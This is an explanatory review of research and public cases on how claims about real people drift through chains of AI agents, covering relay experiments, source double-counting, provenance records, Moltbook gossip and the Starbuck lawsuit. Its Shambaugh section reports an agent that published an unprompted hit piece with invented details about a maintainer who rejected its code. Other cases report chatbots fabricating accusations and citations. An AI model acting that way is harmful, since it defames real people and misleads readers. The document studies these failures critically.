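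| Comments shown to the first agent | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Agent 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly for recall | +0.171 | +0.105 | +0.078 |
| Mostly against recall | −0.066 | −0.058 | −0.047 |

A shift of 0.171 is about half a step on the seven-point scale. It moved the first agent's average verdict from −0.18, mildly against recall, to almost exactly neutral. By the third agent, 54% of the shift had disappeared. When all three agents could read the comments, more of the shift remained, and the later agents' verdicts were 0.032 higher on average.

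The effect that the comments against recall had on the first agent could be due to chance (p = 0.08). The researchers also selected the two sets differently, so the gap between the rows doesn't show that models are easier to push in one direction than the other.

These figures measure opinions, not factual accuracy. There is no agreed answer to whether an official deserves recall, and Hsu and colleagues didn't check whether the agents' reasons were true. An agent could return to its original verdict and still pass on a false statement about a legislator.

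### How the verdicts moved back

Each model had also judged every official from the official evidence alone. In 366 of the 576 handoffs, an agent received a verdict that differed from the one it had reached this way. It changed the inherited verdict in 42% of these cases, and in 22% it went all the way back to its own. On average, agents moved 24% of the distance. Borrowing from mathematical models of how groups form opinions, the researchers treat each handoff as a weighted average:

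new verdict = (1 − w) × inherited verdict + w × own reading of the evidence

The first handoff removed 39% of the shift and the second removed 26%. If w, the weight on the agent's own reading, had stayed the same, each handoff would have removed the same share of the original push. Nobody has tested whether a longer chain would remove the rest.

Agents corrected the inherited verdict more when they disagreed with it more. The average correction was 0.128 when they disagreed by one step and 0.222 when they disagreed by three or more. One step is a third of a point, so if the corrections are on the same scale, agents undid about 38% of a one-step disagreement but at most 22% of a disagreement of three or more steps.

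This pull differs from an attractor in a closed chain because the verdicts seem to return to what the evidence implies about each official. But the researchers didn't rule out the simpler possibility that each model's verdicts were drifting back towards that model's own average.

The prompt may explain part of the correction. It described the previous verdict as "for reference only" and told each agent to form its own judgement from the evidence. An agent shortening an article about a councillor usually has no such instruction. Every agent in the study could also always read the official evidence, so there was no closed chain for comparison. The comments' influence faded under these conditions, but the study doesn't show how much of the fading the evidence caused.

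Using the same model throughout may make a chain less likely to correct itself. In the 366 handoffs, agents copied the inherited verdict exactly 76% of the time when it came from the same model and 53% of the time when it came from a different one. But the shift also shrank in single-model chains.

### Why reasons carried more influence than scores

In a further test, the researchers varied how much of its message each agent passed on. When agents passed on the full message, the later agents' verdicts were 0.097 more favourable to recall than their own reading of the evidence. The difference was 0.067 when agents passed on only the written reason, and 0.021 when they passed on only the verdict and confidence score. These figures have a different baseline from those in the table, so they can be compared only with one another.

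When an agent passes on only a score, the next agent has nothing to weigh against the evidence. A written reason can include only some of the facts, describe them sympathetically or harshly, and state the verdict in words, so the test doesn't show which of these influenced the next agent.

A judging model classified only 4.9% of the reasons as restating a claim from the comments, yet the verdicts that came with the other reasons still moved by 0.147. The tone of the reasons became more negative, from −0.032 to −0.128 on a scale from −1 to +1, and did so in 28 of the 32 cases. Hsu and colleagues conclude that the comments influenced the verdicts through tone rather than argument.

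Another possible explanation is that the comments affected which true facts an agent chose to mention. The judge's count would not show this, because it excluded any point the agent could have taken from the official evidence. For example, an agent that had read hostile comments about Tolvane might begin with the missing signature and leave her denial until the end. A fact-checker would find no error in that text. Detecting the influence would require comparing the text with one written by an agent that had not read the comments.

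### Communities that reread their own articles

The officials' agents had evidence that stayed the same throughout. On the web, the sources change as models publish articles and other models read them. Yi Liu (2026) simulated this in *When Generated Information Returns*, using twelve facts and a false version of each with one detail changed. Five of the facts concern real people: the birth years of the actor Sidse Babett Knudsen and the musician Carlos Santana, Bill Clinton's place in the order of American presidents, and statements by Joe Biden and the German politician Heiko Maas.

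Each community had two writers, both run by the same model. There were four such communities, one each for Kimi-K2.6, Qwen3.8-Flash, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and GLM-5.3-Flash. The simulation had five rounds:

1. In each round, both writers received six items with the false version and two with the true one, along with some other material.
2. Each wrote a short article for a general audience. The instruction didn't ask them to check anything.
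3. After two rounds, the community split into two branches. In one, the writers reread the two articles from the previous round. In the other, they received two more outside items instead.
4. Two judging models, GLM and Qwen, assessed the articles from the fifth round.

Each branch produced 96 articles in the last round. An article could contain a complete false claim without endorsing it, for example by reporting that some people believed it.

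| Articles out of 96 | GLM judge: outside items | GLM judge: reread articles | Qwen judge: outside items | Qwen judge: reread articles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contain the complete false claim | 85 | 92 | 79 | 84 |
| Contain it and don't reject it | 70 | 74 | 64 | 66 |
| Endorse it | 22 | 14 | 19 | 9 |
| Reject it | 15 | 18 | 15 | 18 |
| Endorse the true version | 25 | 22 | 23 | 22 |

According to the GLM judge, rereading raised the share of articles with the complete false claim by 7.29 percentage points and lowered endorsement by 8.33 points. According to the Qwen judge, the share rose by 5.2 points and endorsement fell by 10.4 points.

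One of the false claims was that a NASA briefing on Mars took place in Houston rather than Washington. With rereading, the writers stopped presenting Houston as the location but kept reporting that some accounts said so. In the memory products that Kwon tested, claims lost their attribution and became statements of fact. Here the articles more often attributed the claim, but they still contained the false detail, which the next writer could use.

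### How firm the two effects are

The rise in false claims amounts to seven articles. Its 95% interval, 2.08 to 13.54 points, excludes zero, but it reflects only the uncertainty from the choice of facts, not from the choice of models. Kimi accounted for six of the seven extra articles. With the Qwen judge, Kimi's count rose by seven, DeepSeek's fell by two and the others stayed the same. The rise is therefore better evidence about Kimi than about language models in general.

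The fall in endorsement is less certain, with an interval from −22.92 to 6.25 points. Both judges found a fall. Endorsement also fell in a small repeat with four of the facts and two of the models, from seven of 16 articles to three. Over the last three rounds together, the count fell from 66 of 288 articles to 41. A fall is plausible, but the experiment can't show how large it would be with other facts.

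The number of false claims left unrejected matters most to a person in the story, and its interval again includes zero (−4.17 to 11.46 points). For the five facts about real people, the counts in Yi Liu's results add up to 28 of 40 articles in both branches with either judge, so the whole increase on this measure came from facts about other subjects.

A much larger effect appeared in the branch without rereading, where 85 of 96 articles already contained the false claim. Its writers received about three false items for every true one and repeated most of what they received. Clinton was an exception. In the last round, no article repeated the claim that he was the 43rd president without rejecting it, probably because the models knew he was the 42nd. What a model learned in training can serve as another source, but it may not include enough about an obscure official to do so.

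### The misquoted speaker

Maas had said that Thai politics should not be conducted from German soil. The false version dropped the "not". Without rereading, six of the eight final articles contained the misquotation without rejecting it. With rereading, four did. Both judges gave the same counts.

A false claim can therefore become less common when writers reread their own community's articles. Yi Liu suggests that the returning articles may have carried a weaker version of the claim, but didn't test this. The difference is only two articles, so it could also be due to chance. Biden's altered statement, in which "I never said I oppose fracking" became "I always said I oppose fracking", appeared unrejected in all eight articles in both branches, so rereading could not have made that result worse.

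### Why removing a detail from old articles did little

If false details survive because writers reread old articles, editing those articles might help. Yi Liu tested this by replacing the false detail with a vaguer phrase of the same length. In an article about the NASA briefing, "place the event in Houston" became "place it in one location". Two models then wrote new articles from either the original or the edited versions.

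For the twelve facts, the GLM judge found that 35 of the 48 new articles based on the originals did not reject the false claim, compared with 36 of the 48 based on the edited versions. In a repeat, both counts were 36. The Qwen judge's counts were 38 for the originals and 34 for the edited versions the first time, and 34 and 35 in the repeat.

The edits did little because the writers still received outside items with the false version. One article based on an edited text again said that "Most community posts place the event in Houston". More than half of the old articles also stayed unedited because they didn't meet the conditions for an edit, which limited how much the average could change.

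Old articles can still affect what agents repeat. In a test with a separate set of three facts, GLM stopped repeating a false quotation in both rounds after the quotation was edited out, but DeepSeek stopped in only one.

This is discouraging for someone who persuades one newspaper to correct an article about them. If six other sites still carry the accusation, a model can find it there and put it into its next summary. Correcting or removing those sites' versions should help more, but the experiment never changed the outside items, so it doesn't show by how much.

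### Ten reports can be one source

A second report about a person is useful only if it adds something. Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (*Copies Are Not Confirmations*, 2026) examined 200,000 English news articles from 2017 to 2019 and found that 18.9% had a near-copy at another outlet. Many of these were agency stories or articles shared among newspapers with the same owner.

They then used 80 false claims about invented people to test whether models treat copies of a claim as confirmation of it. The table shows how often each model accepted the claims as true.

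| Model | One report | Three identical copies | Three copies and a note that they share one source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 | 6% | 71% | 74% |
| phi4 | 21% | 90% | 82% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 93% | 100% | 79% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64% | 76% | 0% |

The two small models at the top were far more likely to accept a claim after seeing it three times. The increases for the Gemini models could be chance, but Flash had little room to increase because it already accepted almost every claim after one report. Only Gemini 2.5 Pro responded strongly to the note. It rejected every claim, true or false, although it had accepted most of the false ones after a single report without a note. It apparently treated the note as a warning rather than as a reason to count the three reports as one.

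No model can solve this by reading the reports more carefully, as Bara (2026), in *Epistemic Sybil Resistance*, proves. Suppose the allegation against Tolvane is as likely to be true as false, two newspapers say it is true, and each newspaper is right 70% of the time. If the second newspaper copied the first, the probability that the allegation is true is still 70%. If the two investigated independently, it is

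0.7² / (0.7² + 0.3²) ≈ 84.5%

The articles can be worded identically in both cases. A reader who sees only the articles therefore has to give the same answer for both, and that answer will be wrong by at least 7.2 percentage points in one of them.

The error grows with the number of copies. In Bara's experiment, a small model estimated an invented company's revenue from the same memo up to 32 times. A program then combined the estimates as if they were independent, producing ranges that should have contained the true figure 95% of the time. The ranges contained it 94% of the time with one estimate, but only 26% of the time with 32.

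Removing copies before a model sees them works better than warning it about them. Metales and colleagues inserted claims into 15,084 real news articles and showed phi4 only one report from each group of copies. Without this filtering, phi4 accepted between 57% and 67% of false claims. With it, phi4 accepted 9% when the copies were exact and 14% when they were reworded, and its acceptance of true claims fell by 2.4 percentage points. But the method for finding reworded copies detected only 17% of cases where human journalists had written different articles from the same source. Two differently written stories about Tolvane that both depend on one former colleague would probably still count as two separate reports.

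### What recorded origins can add

If readers can't tell from the text where a claim came from, someone has to record its source. *Grading the Narrators* (Raja, 2026) explains a method that Islamic scholars developed for this over several centuries. Each report of something the Prophet Muhammad said came with the names of everyone who passed it on. Scholars graded each of these people for honesty and precision, and rated the chain by its weakest member. They also examined the content separately, because reliable people could still pass on a mistake.

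Raja applied the same rules to agents, using 20,000 claims from physics textbooks. The system held back every claim that had passed through an agent with a failing grade, but it could work out the right grade for only three of four agents. It failed with the agent that made the most errors because that agent had handled too few of the claims used for grading.

Cao and Dou (2026), in *Tracking and Limiting Unsupported Claim Propagation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, passed claims that Wikipedia neither supports nor contradicts through a chain of five agents. In some chains, the agents received only the previous text. In others, the agents also received a record with the claim's source, any evidence, its history and a label showing whether it had support.

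| Chain | Same meaning after five hops, text only | Same meaning after five hops, with records |
|---|---|---|
| One model throughout | 62.67% | 96.95% |
| Five different models | 31.33% | 95.73% |

The share of added, unsupported material also fell, from 31% to 2% with one model and from 59% to 3% with five. The records may not explain the whole drop, because agents with records filled in a form that had a field for the claim, while the others wrote a plain-text summary. Copying a claim into a field is easier, and format alone made a large difference to weak models in Zeng's relay. Cao and Dou didn't test the form without the records.

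The records contained no new evidence about whether any claim was true, so an unsupported accusation reached the end of the chain in its original wording. This is still better for Tolvane than an exaggerated version, because the reader can see that nobody has confirmed the accusation.

Agents also have to give the records the right weight. *Recognizing Study Lineage Is Not Enough* (2026) reports that models checking medical claims give too much weight to several papers from the same trial. Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, found that telling models to count each source once can make their answers worse. They gave models six reports from two sources, in puzzles with a known correct probability. When the reports from one source made separate errors, each report added some information. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol followed the instruction exactly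 in all 744 of these puzzles, and their answers got worse. Claude Haiku 5.5's answers also got worse when the reports made separate errors, but the instruction improved them when the reports were pure copies or depended heavily on one another.

News about people includes both reprints and new reporting. A reprinted interview with Tolvane's former colleague adds nothing, but a second reporter who interviews the same colleague may notice a contradiction. A useful record would therefore show whether the second outlet did its own reporting.

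Training may help models use such records. In *Provenance-Aware Belief Updating in Human-AI Feedback Loops*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained two small models on yes-or-no questions with reports marked as either new observations or repeats. After eight repeats of the same evidence, these models' confidence had drifted about 90% less than that of models with ordinary training on the same task. The models trained with marked reports still responded to new evidence. The questions were artificial, and every report had a correct label, which is rarely true of news articles.

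A record can also be misleading. *From Agent Traces to Trust* points out that a cited source may be relevant to a claim without supporting it, so somebody has to compare the two. People who want to appear independent may hide where they got their information, as Bara notes. Even an honest record can't rule out a connection that nobody wrote down. For example, two newspapers may list different sources for a story about Tolvane when both sources heard it from the same former colleague.

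## Has this drift been seen outside experiments?

Researchers who build their own chains have every version of the text, but in public cases they often have only the last. To show that a claim drifted between agents, they need at least two versions and evidence that the second agent read the first agent's text. Most public cases don't meet both requirements. In some, one model makes a false claim about a real person, and in others, several models make similar claims with no known link between them. The best-documented sequence, which involves the programmer Scott Shambaugh, passed through people as well as models.

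### Can chatbots gossip?

In *AI Gossip*, the philosophers Krueger and Osler (2025) argue that chatbots can gossip. They define gossip as talk between a speaker and a hearer about someone absent. It must go beyond common knowledge, and it typically judges the person for breaking some norm. News that a colleague has a cold isn't gossip, but "I hear Carmen is a nightmare to work with" is. Gossip may be true, and it usually feels intimate, as if the speaker had chosen it for the hearer.

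Companies design chatbots to feel personal, with friendly voices and memories of earlier conversations. The philosophers Krueger and Osler argue that this gives a chatbot's remarks about other people some of the intimacy of gossip, though they don't think chatbots are conscious or have motives for gossiping.

The philosophers Krueger and Osler use the term "bot-to-user gossip" for cases where a chatbot gives someone an unsupported negative judgement of a third person. In "bot-to-bot gossip", one system's judgement reaches another system, for example through training data. They call this second kind "feral" because the norms that restrain human gossip don't apply to it. A person who tells a wildly implausible story about a colleague may lose the listener's trust, but bots have no such relationship to protect. Krueger and Osler therefore expect bots to keep embellishing claims, which could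 spread without the knowledge of the person concerned.

Agents in a chain lack the social limits on human gossip, but this doesn't show that claims will become wilder. Nobody objected to anything in Ghafouri and Ferrara's chains either, and those texts mostly became shorter and calmer. An accusation passed between bots might become blander and lose its "allegedly", which could make it easier to believe than a wild story.

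Some of Krueger and Osler's examples involve only one model. In 2023, ChatGPT falsely accused an Australian mayor, an American radio host and a law professor of crimes or misconduct. In the professor's case, it cited a newspaper article that doesn't exist. Krueger and Osler don't show that any other model repeated these errors. They also predict that people will deliberately feed gossip to bots so that it spreads, according to the University of Exeter's *Feral AI gossip with the potential to spread damage and shame*.

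### What chatbots wrote about Kevin Roose

Krueger and Osler's main case is Kevin Roose, a technology reporter at the New York Times. In early 2023, he wrote about a long conversation with Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which called itself Sydney, declared its love for him and urged him to leave his wife. The article went viral, and Microsoft severely restricted the chatbot.

Friends and readers later sent Roose screenshots of hostile answers about him from other chatbots. The answer from Google's Gemini included the claim that his "focus on sensationalism can sometimes overshadow deeper analysis". Meta's Llama 3 produced several paragraphs about his supposed faults, including that he had manipulated Sydney, and ended with "I hate Kevin Roose". Krueger and Osler note that the answers included no proof for these criticisms.

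The proposed explanation is training data. AI researchers thought developers had probably collected online discussions of Sydney and trained other models on them. In an excerpt from his article on Longreads, Roose writes that the systems "learned to associate my name with the demise of a prominent chatbot". This explanation doesn't require any model to have processed another model's text, because people wrote the articles about Sydney.

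Krueger and Osler go further and treat the case as bot-to-bot gossip. Their main reason is that no human, "as far as we know", had accused Roose of sensationalism or of manipulating Sydney, so the criticism must have started with the bots. They don't report searching the coverage for such accusations, and at least one reader of a viral article would very likely have called it sensational.

Each model could have produced the criticism by itself. The question "How do you feel about Kevin Roose?" asks for an opinion, and sensationalism is a common complaint about journalists. Models trained on the same articles could easily give similar answers. The screenshots also came from people who had noticed something odd, so they don't show how often the same chatbots gave friendly or neutral answers.

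Nobody has traced a chain of transmission in this case. To do so, researchers would need to find a chatbot's criticism of Roose in a later model's training data and show that the later model wouldn't have made the same criticism without it. Companies rarely let outsiders inspect their training data. The hostile answers are therefore best treated as separate outputs from models with a common source.

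### Gossip on a forum for agents

Agents write publicly about one another on Moltbook, a Reddit-style forum that opened in January 2026. *Do AI Agents Gossip?* (Hua, Lin and Hsieh, 2026) compared posts from Moltbook's first seven weeks with posts people wrote from 2004 to 2024 on six boards of PTT, one of Taiwan's largest bulletin boards. The study counted posts as gossip if they praised or criticized a specific third party who wasn't taking part in the thread.

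The researchers drew 1,500 random posts from each site and used a model to label them. On Moltbook, 860 of the 1,500 contained automated messages about crypto tokens, so they also calculated rates for the other 640. The first four rows of the table come from these samples, and the rest come from larger sets of gossip posts and their replies.

| Measure | PTT (people) | Moltbook (agents) |
|---|---|---|
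| Posts with gossip | 35.4% | 2.5% |
| The same, without gossip about human celebrities | 13.8% | 2.3% |
| Posts with gossip, without token messages | – | 5.8% |
| The same, without gossip about human celebrities | – | 5.3% |
| First reply agrees with the judgement | 55.0% | 73.8% |
| At least one reply challenges it | 65.1% | 21.3% |
| No challenge after the first agreeing reply | 44.7% | 83.6% |

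Excluding gossip about human celebrities, gossip was 2.6 to 6 times as common on PTT as on Moltbook, depending on whether the token messages count. The choice of boards affects this comparison. A board about relationships supplied 9% of the PTT sample but 39% of its gossip about people other than celebrities. On PTT's basketball board, the rate without celebrities was only 1.4%, lower than Moltbook's.

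Only 37 Moltbook posts in the sample contained gossip. About 24 of them (65%) gossiped about other agents and about eight (22%) about the agent's own human operator, so the sample shows little about how agents discuss real people.

Agents and people also cited different kinds of evidence when judging their peers. People on PTT, writing about peers such as partners and friends, cited first-hand experience in 49.2% of cases and a quotation or document in 8.7%. Agents on Moltbook, writing about other agents, cited first-hand experience in 17.3% and a quotation or document in 36.8%. Topic could explain much of this difference, because 404 of the 423 human cases came from the relationship board. A post about an ex usually describes something the writer experienced, while agents mostly know one another through text.

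Openly passing on a rumour with no other source was rare on both sites, at 1% of cases or less. But the agents gave no source for 33.8% of their judgements, compared with 23.6% for people. Some of these unsourced judgements could be retellings that had lost their attribution, but the study couldn't detect this because it didn't track claims across threads.

### How much weight the lack of challenges can bear

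The difference in challenges is the study's strongest result, and it fits Krueger and Osler's view that gossip among bots goes unchecked. The percentages are based on threads with at least one relevant reply, where challenges appeared in 110 of 169 human threads and 13 of 61 agent threads. Moltbook threads were shorter, which leaves less room for disagreement. But among threads with at least three relevant replies, challenges still appeared in 65.5% of human threads and 27.8% of agent threads.

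All the labels came from Claude models, and some of the agents on Moltbook may run on the same family of models, so the labeller and the writers could miss the same things. Two human annotators checked samples of the labels. On whether a post was gossip, the model's agreement with them was 0.74 and 0.44, and their agreement with each other was 0.53, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. After Hua and colleagues corrected for labelling errors in the replies, challenges were still between 1.5 and 3.6 times as common in human threads. The corrected figures for individual replies were too uncertain to show a difference.

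The sites also differ in language, with Mandarin on PTT and English on Moltbook. Their communities may have different habits because PTT has posts going back two decades and Moltbook is seven weeks old, but the rate of challenges on PTT stayed flat from 2013 to 2023, so age may matter little.

Some of the unchallenged judgements may have been correct, but the study didn't check. Agreement in the replies also doesn't show that a claim spread or changed. To detect drift, researchers would have to find the same claim in a later post and compare the wording.

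### The agent that wrote about Scott Shambaugh

Shambaugh is a volunteer who helps maintain matplotlib, a widely used tool for drawing graphs in Python. In February 2026, an agent named MJ Rathbun submitted a change to matplotlib's code. The agent ran on OpenClaw, free software that lets people run agents on their own computers. Shambaugh rejected the change because the project requires that a human understand any new code. He had also set the task aside for beginners.

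The agent researched Shambaugh and published a blog post that called the rejection prejudice and attributed it to insecurity. Shambaugh writes in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (The Shamblog, 2026) that the post ignored the context and presented invented details as fact. He worried about how other agents would interpret the post, for example if an employer asked ChatGPT to review his job application. He gives no example of this happening.

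Some people believed the post. Shambaugh estimates that about a quarter of the comments he saw online sided with the agent, mostly where someone had linked directly to its blog. The agent later published an apology but left the original post online.

Its operator then came forward anonymously and described the project as a social experiment. In a statement on The Shamblog, the operator said they had told the agent to blog about its work but hadn't asked for the attack or read it before it appeared. Their messages were usually short, such as "respond how you want". After the agent reported negative reactions, they told it to "act more professional".

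The operator also shared the file that defined the agent's personality. It included the lines "Have strong opinions" and "Don't stand down", and an instruction to stop hedging with "it depends". OpenClaw agents can edit this file, and the operator didn't know when some of the lines had appeared.

Shambaugh puts the odds at 75% that the agent acted without direction, 20% that the operator directed or approved the attack, and 5% that a human wrote it while posing as an agent. The evidence that the agent acted without direction includes long posts that appeared too quickly for a person to have researched and written them. But the operator is anonymous and may have made up the whole statement. In *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article*, 404 Media also doubted that anyone could use the information then online to verify that the agent acted independently.

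To support the 5% figure, Shambaugh cites an early estimate from Tsinghua University that people posing as agents produced 54% of the activity on Moltbook. If this estimate is even roughly right, the comparison between Moltbook and PTT is partly between two groups of people.

The attack looks like the error of a single agent, since nothing shows that it started as another agent's claim. But the operator switched the agent between models from several companies, and the agent relied on files to remember anything from one session to the next, so one model may have worked from another's notes about Shambaugh. Nobody can check this, because the only public logs cover the agent's actions on GitHub, the site that hosts the code.

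### How false quotations reached a news site

The news site Ars Technica covered the story and attributed quotations to Shambaugh that he had never written. Its editor confirmed this, and the reporter responsible, Benj Edwards, explained how it happened. Harrison Dupré, in *Ars Technica Fires Reporter After AI Controversy Involving Fabricated Quotes*, reports his explanation, which makes it possible to follow the words through each step:

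1. Shambaugh published his account on 12 February 2026.
2. Edwards tried to extract exact quotations from it with an experimental tool based on Claude Code. The tool didn't work.
3. He asked ChatGPT to help him find out why. During that exchange, he ended up with a paraphrase of Shambaugh's words.
4. He mistook the paraphrase for the original and put it in the article as quotations. Ars Technica published the article on 13 February.
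5. Shambaugh pointed out the error, and the site removed the article. On 15 February, its editor published a note confirming that an AI tool had fabricated the quotations, and apologised.

404 Media says that the site removed the article later the same day, while TheWrap's *Ars Technica Fires Reporter Over AI-Generated Quotes* puts the removal two days later. The later date may be that of the editor's note.

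It is less clear whether ChatGPT had the text of Shambaugh's post. His blog blocks AI tools, so he guessed that ChatGPT couldn't open the page and made up plausible quotations. But Edwards described getting a paraphrase, which suggests that ChatGPT did have the text. If so, ChatGPT changed the wording, and the false claim that these were Shambaugh's exact words arose when Edwards used them as quotations.

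This case involved a chain of people and software in which a person made the last change. Only one model is known to have changed the words, so it isn't drift between agents. Edwards said he was working from bed with a fever and very little sleep. Anyone who compared the quotations with the blog could have caught the error, but the quotations sounded right. The ones Shambaugh and 404 Media reprinted warn about the risks of autonomous agents, a subject Shambaugh had written about himself.

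The false quotations also didn't repeat or build on the agent's accusations. These were two separate AI errors about the same man, made within days of each other.

### Later retellings of the same story

Edwards then became the subject of an AI summary himself, in a public list of AI incidents kept by the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation. The summary in *Ars Technica Fires Reporter After AI-Generated Fabricated Quotes Published* (2026) is labelled "AI generated" and correctly states that an article he co-wrote contained fabricated quotations and that the site fired him.

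It leaves out his explanation that he had confused a paraphrase with a quotation, and his statement that humans wrote the article. It also omits who reported the firing. Harrison Dupré confirmed it for the magazine Futurism, but Ars Technica and its owner didn't reply to her, and Edwards said he couldn't comment. A note on the OECD page says that both AI tools played a part in "generating content", although Edwards had said that the Claude-based tool failed and was never meant to generate the article.

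This resembles the levelling and lost attribution in the experiments, and it concerns a real, named person. But it is weak evidence of drift, because a two-sentence summary has to omit a lot, and nobody can tell whether the missing details were in the source without knowing which article the model used.

A clearer example appears in the comments below Shambaugh's second post, because the source is on the same page. Shambaugh had written that "about a quarter of the comments I've seen" sided with the agent. One commenter, who says it is an OpenClaw agent called Ember whose human posts on its behalf, calls this "the 25% persuasion rate you mention". This turns one person's rough impression of some comments into a precise-sounding measure of persuasion. If an agent really wrote the comment, it made the claim firmer in a single hop, which resembles the loss of hedges in the experiments.

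Human reporters also made the claim sound more certain. Harrison Dupré wrote that an agent "seemingly" published the attack, while TheWrap stated it as fact. Shambaugh also stated it as fact in his first post, but later settled on a probability of 75%.

These are single examples, and nobody seems to know how common such cases are. Matias (2026), who studies online communities, linked to Shambaugh's post in November and asked whether anyone was collecting examples of harassment by AI agents. He expected both deliberate and unintended cases to become more common.

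### Why Robby Starbuck's case is hard to trace

Ars Technica could correct its error because it appeared in one article with two named writers. Robby Starbuck, an American conservative activist, has a harder problem. According to PPC Land's *Activist sues Google over AI generated false claims in second tech lawsuit*, he sued Google in Delaware for $15 million on 22 October 2025. In his *Complaint* (2025), he says that for nearly two years Google's AI products gave users a false biography of him that accused him of serious crimes.

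The suit covers the chatbot Bard, its successor Gemini, and Gemma, a family of models that people can download. According to Particle.news' *Robby Starbuck Sues Google, Alleging AI Defamed Him With Fabricated Crimes*, the complaint also alleges that Starbuck sent Google several letters demanding that it stop, and that the models cited nonexistent articles from mainstream news outlets.

Invented sources make a claim very hard to correct. In the Munich case, the court could compare Google's overview with the pages it linked to, but Starbuck can't ask a newspaper to withdraw an article it never published. There is also no fixed text to remove, because a chatbot writes a new answer each time someone asks. A fix to one product may not reach another, and Google can't update copies of Gemma that people have already downloaded.

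Google and Starbuck disagree about how long the problem lasted. A Google spokesperson said the claims mostly concerned errors in Bard that the company had "addressed in 2023". Starbuck says the false statements continued and also came from the newer models. He could be right even if Google fixed Bard, because Gemini or Gemma could have made similar errors later.

It is also unknown whether the false claims moved from one model to another. Google may have trained the models on some of the same data, or a newer model may have learned from text about Bard's errors. Each model could also have invented accusations independently. The lawsuit adds a risk because news reports now put Starbuck's name beside the accusations to say that they are false. An agent that shortened such a report and dropped the word "false" would recreate the claim, with a real article as its apparent source.

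The number of people who saw the claims is also disputed. The complaint puts it at about 2,843,917 users, according to Particle.news, but Google argued that Starbuck had not shown that anyone saw or believed them. Google's records are probably the best way to find out how many people saw them.

*Starbuck v. Google LLC* (2026) is still at an early stage. On 24 July, Judge Meghan Adams of the Delaware Superior Court denied Google's motion to dismiss, but she did not decide whether Google is liable. Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026) reports that she relied on ordinary defamation precedents and left the new questions about AI for later. In September, Calvert's *Defamation by AI Hallucination* (2026) was still discussing how Starbuck might prove his case.

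Because Starbuck is a public figure, he has to show "actual malice", meaning that Google knew the claims were false or recklessly ignored the possibility. He argues in part that Google deliberately built a bias against him into its model, which he says he learned from the chatbot. Adams called the theory "sensational" but wouldn't reject it before seeing evidence, because a model might be able to examine its own programming.

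A chatbot's explanation is poor evidence unless something else supports it. The same system that invented the accusations could have invented a reason for them, especially if the question suggested one. Records of its training and of Google's response to the letters would be far more reliable. Wulfsohn (2026), in *Conservative activist Robby Starbuck notches major legal win against Google*, reports that the case will proceed to discovery, when each side can demand documents from the other. Starbuck's lawyers could then ask for training data and chat logs that outside researchers can't obtain, which might show whether the models learned the accusations from a common source, took them from one another or invented them separately.
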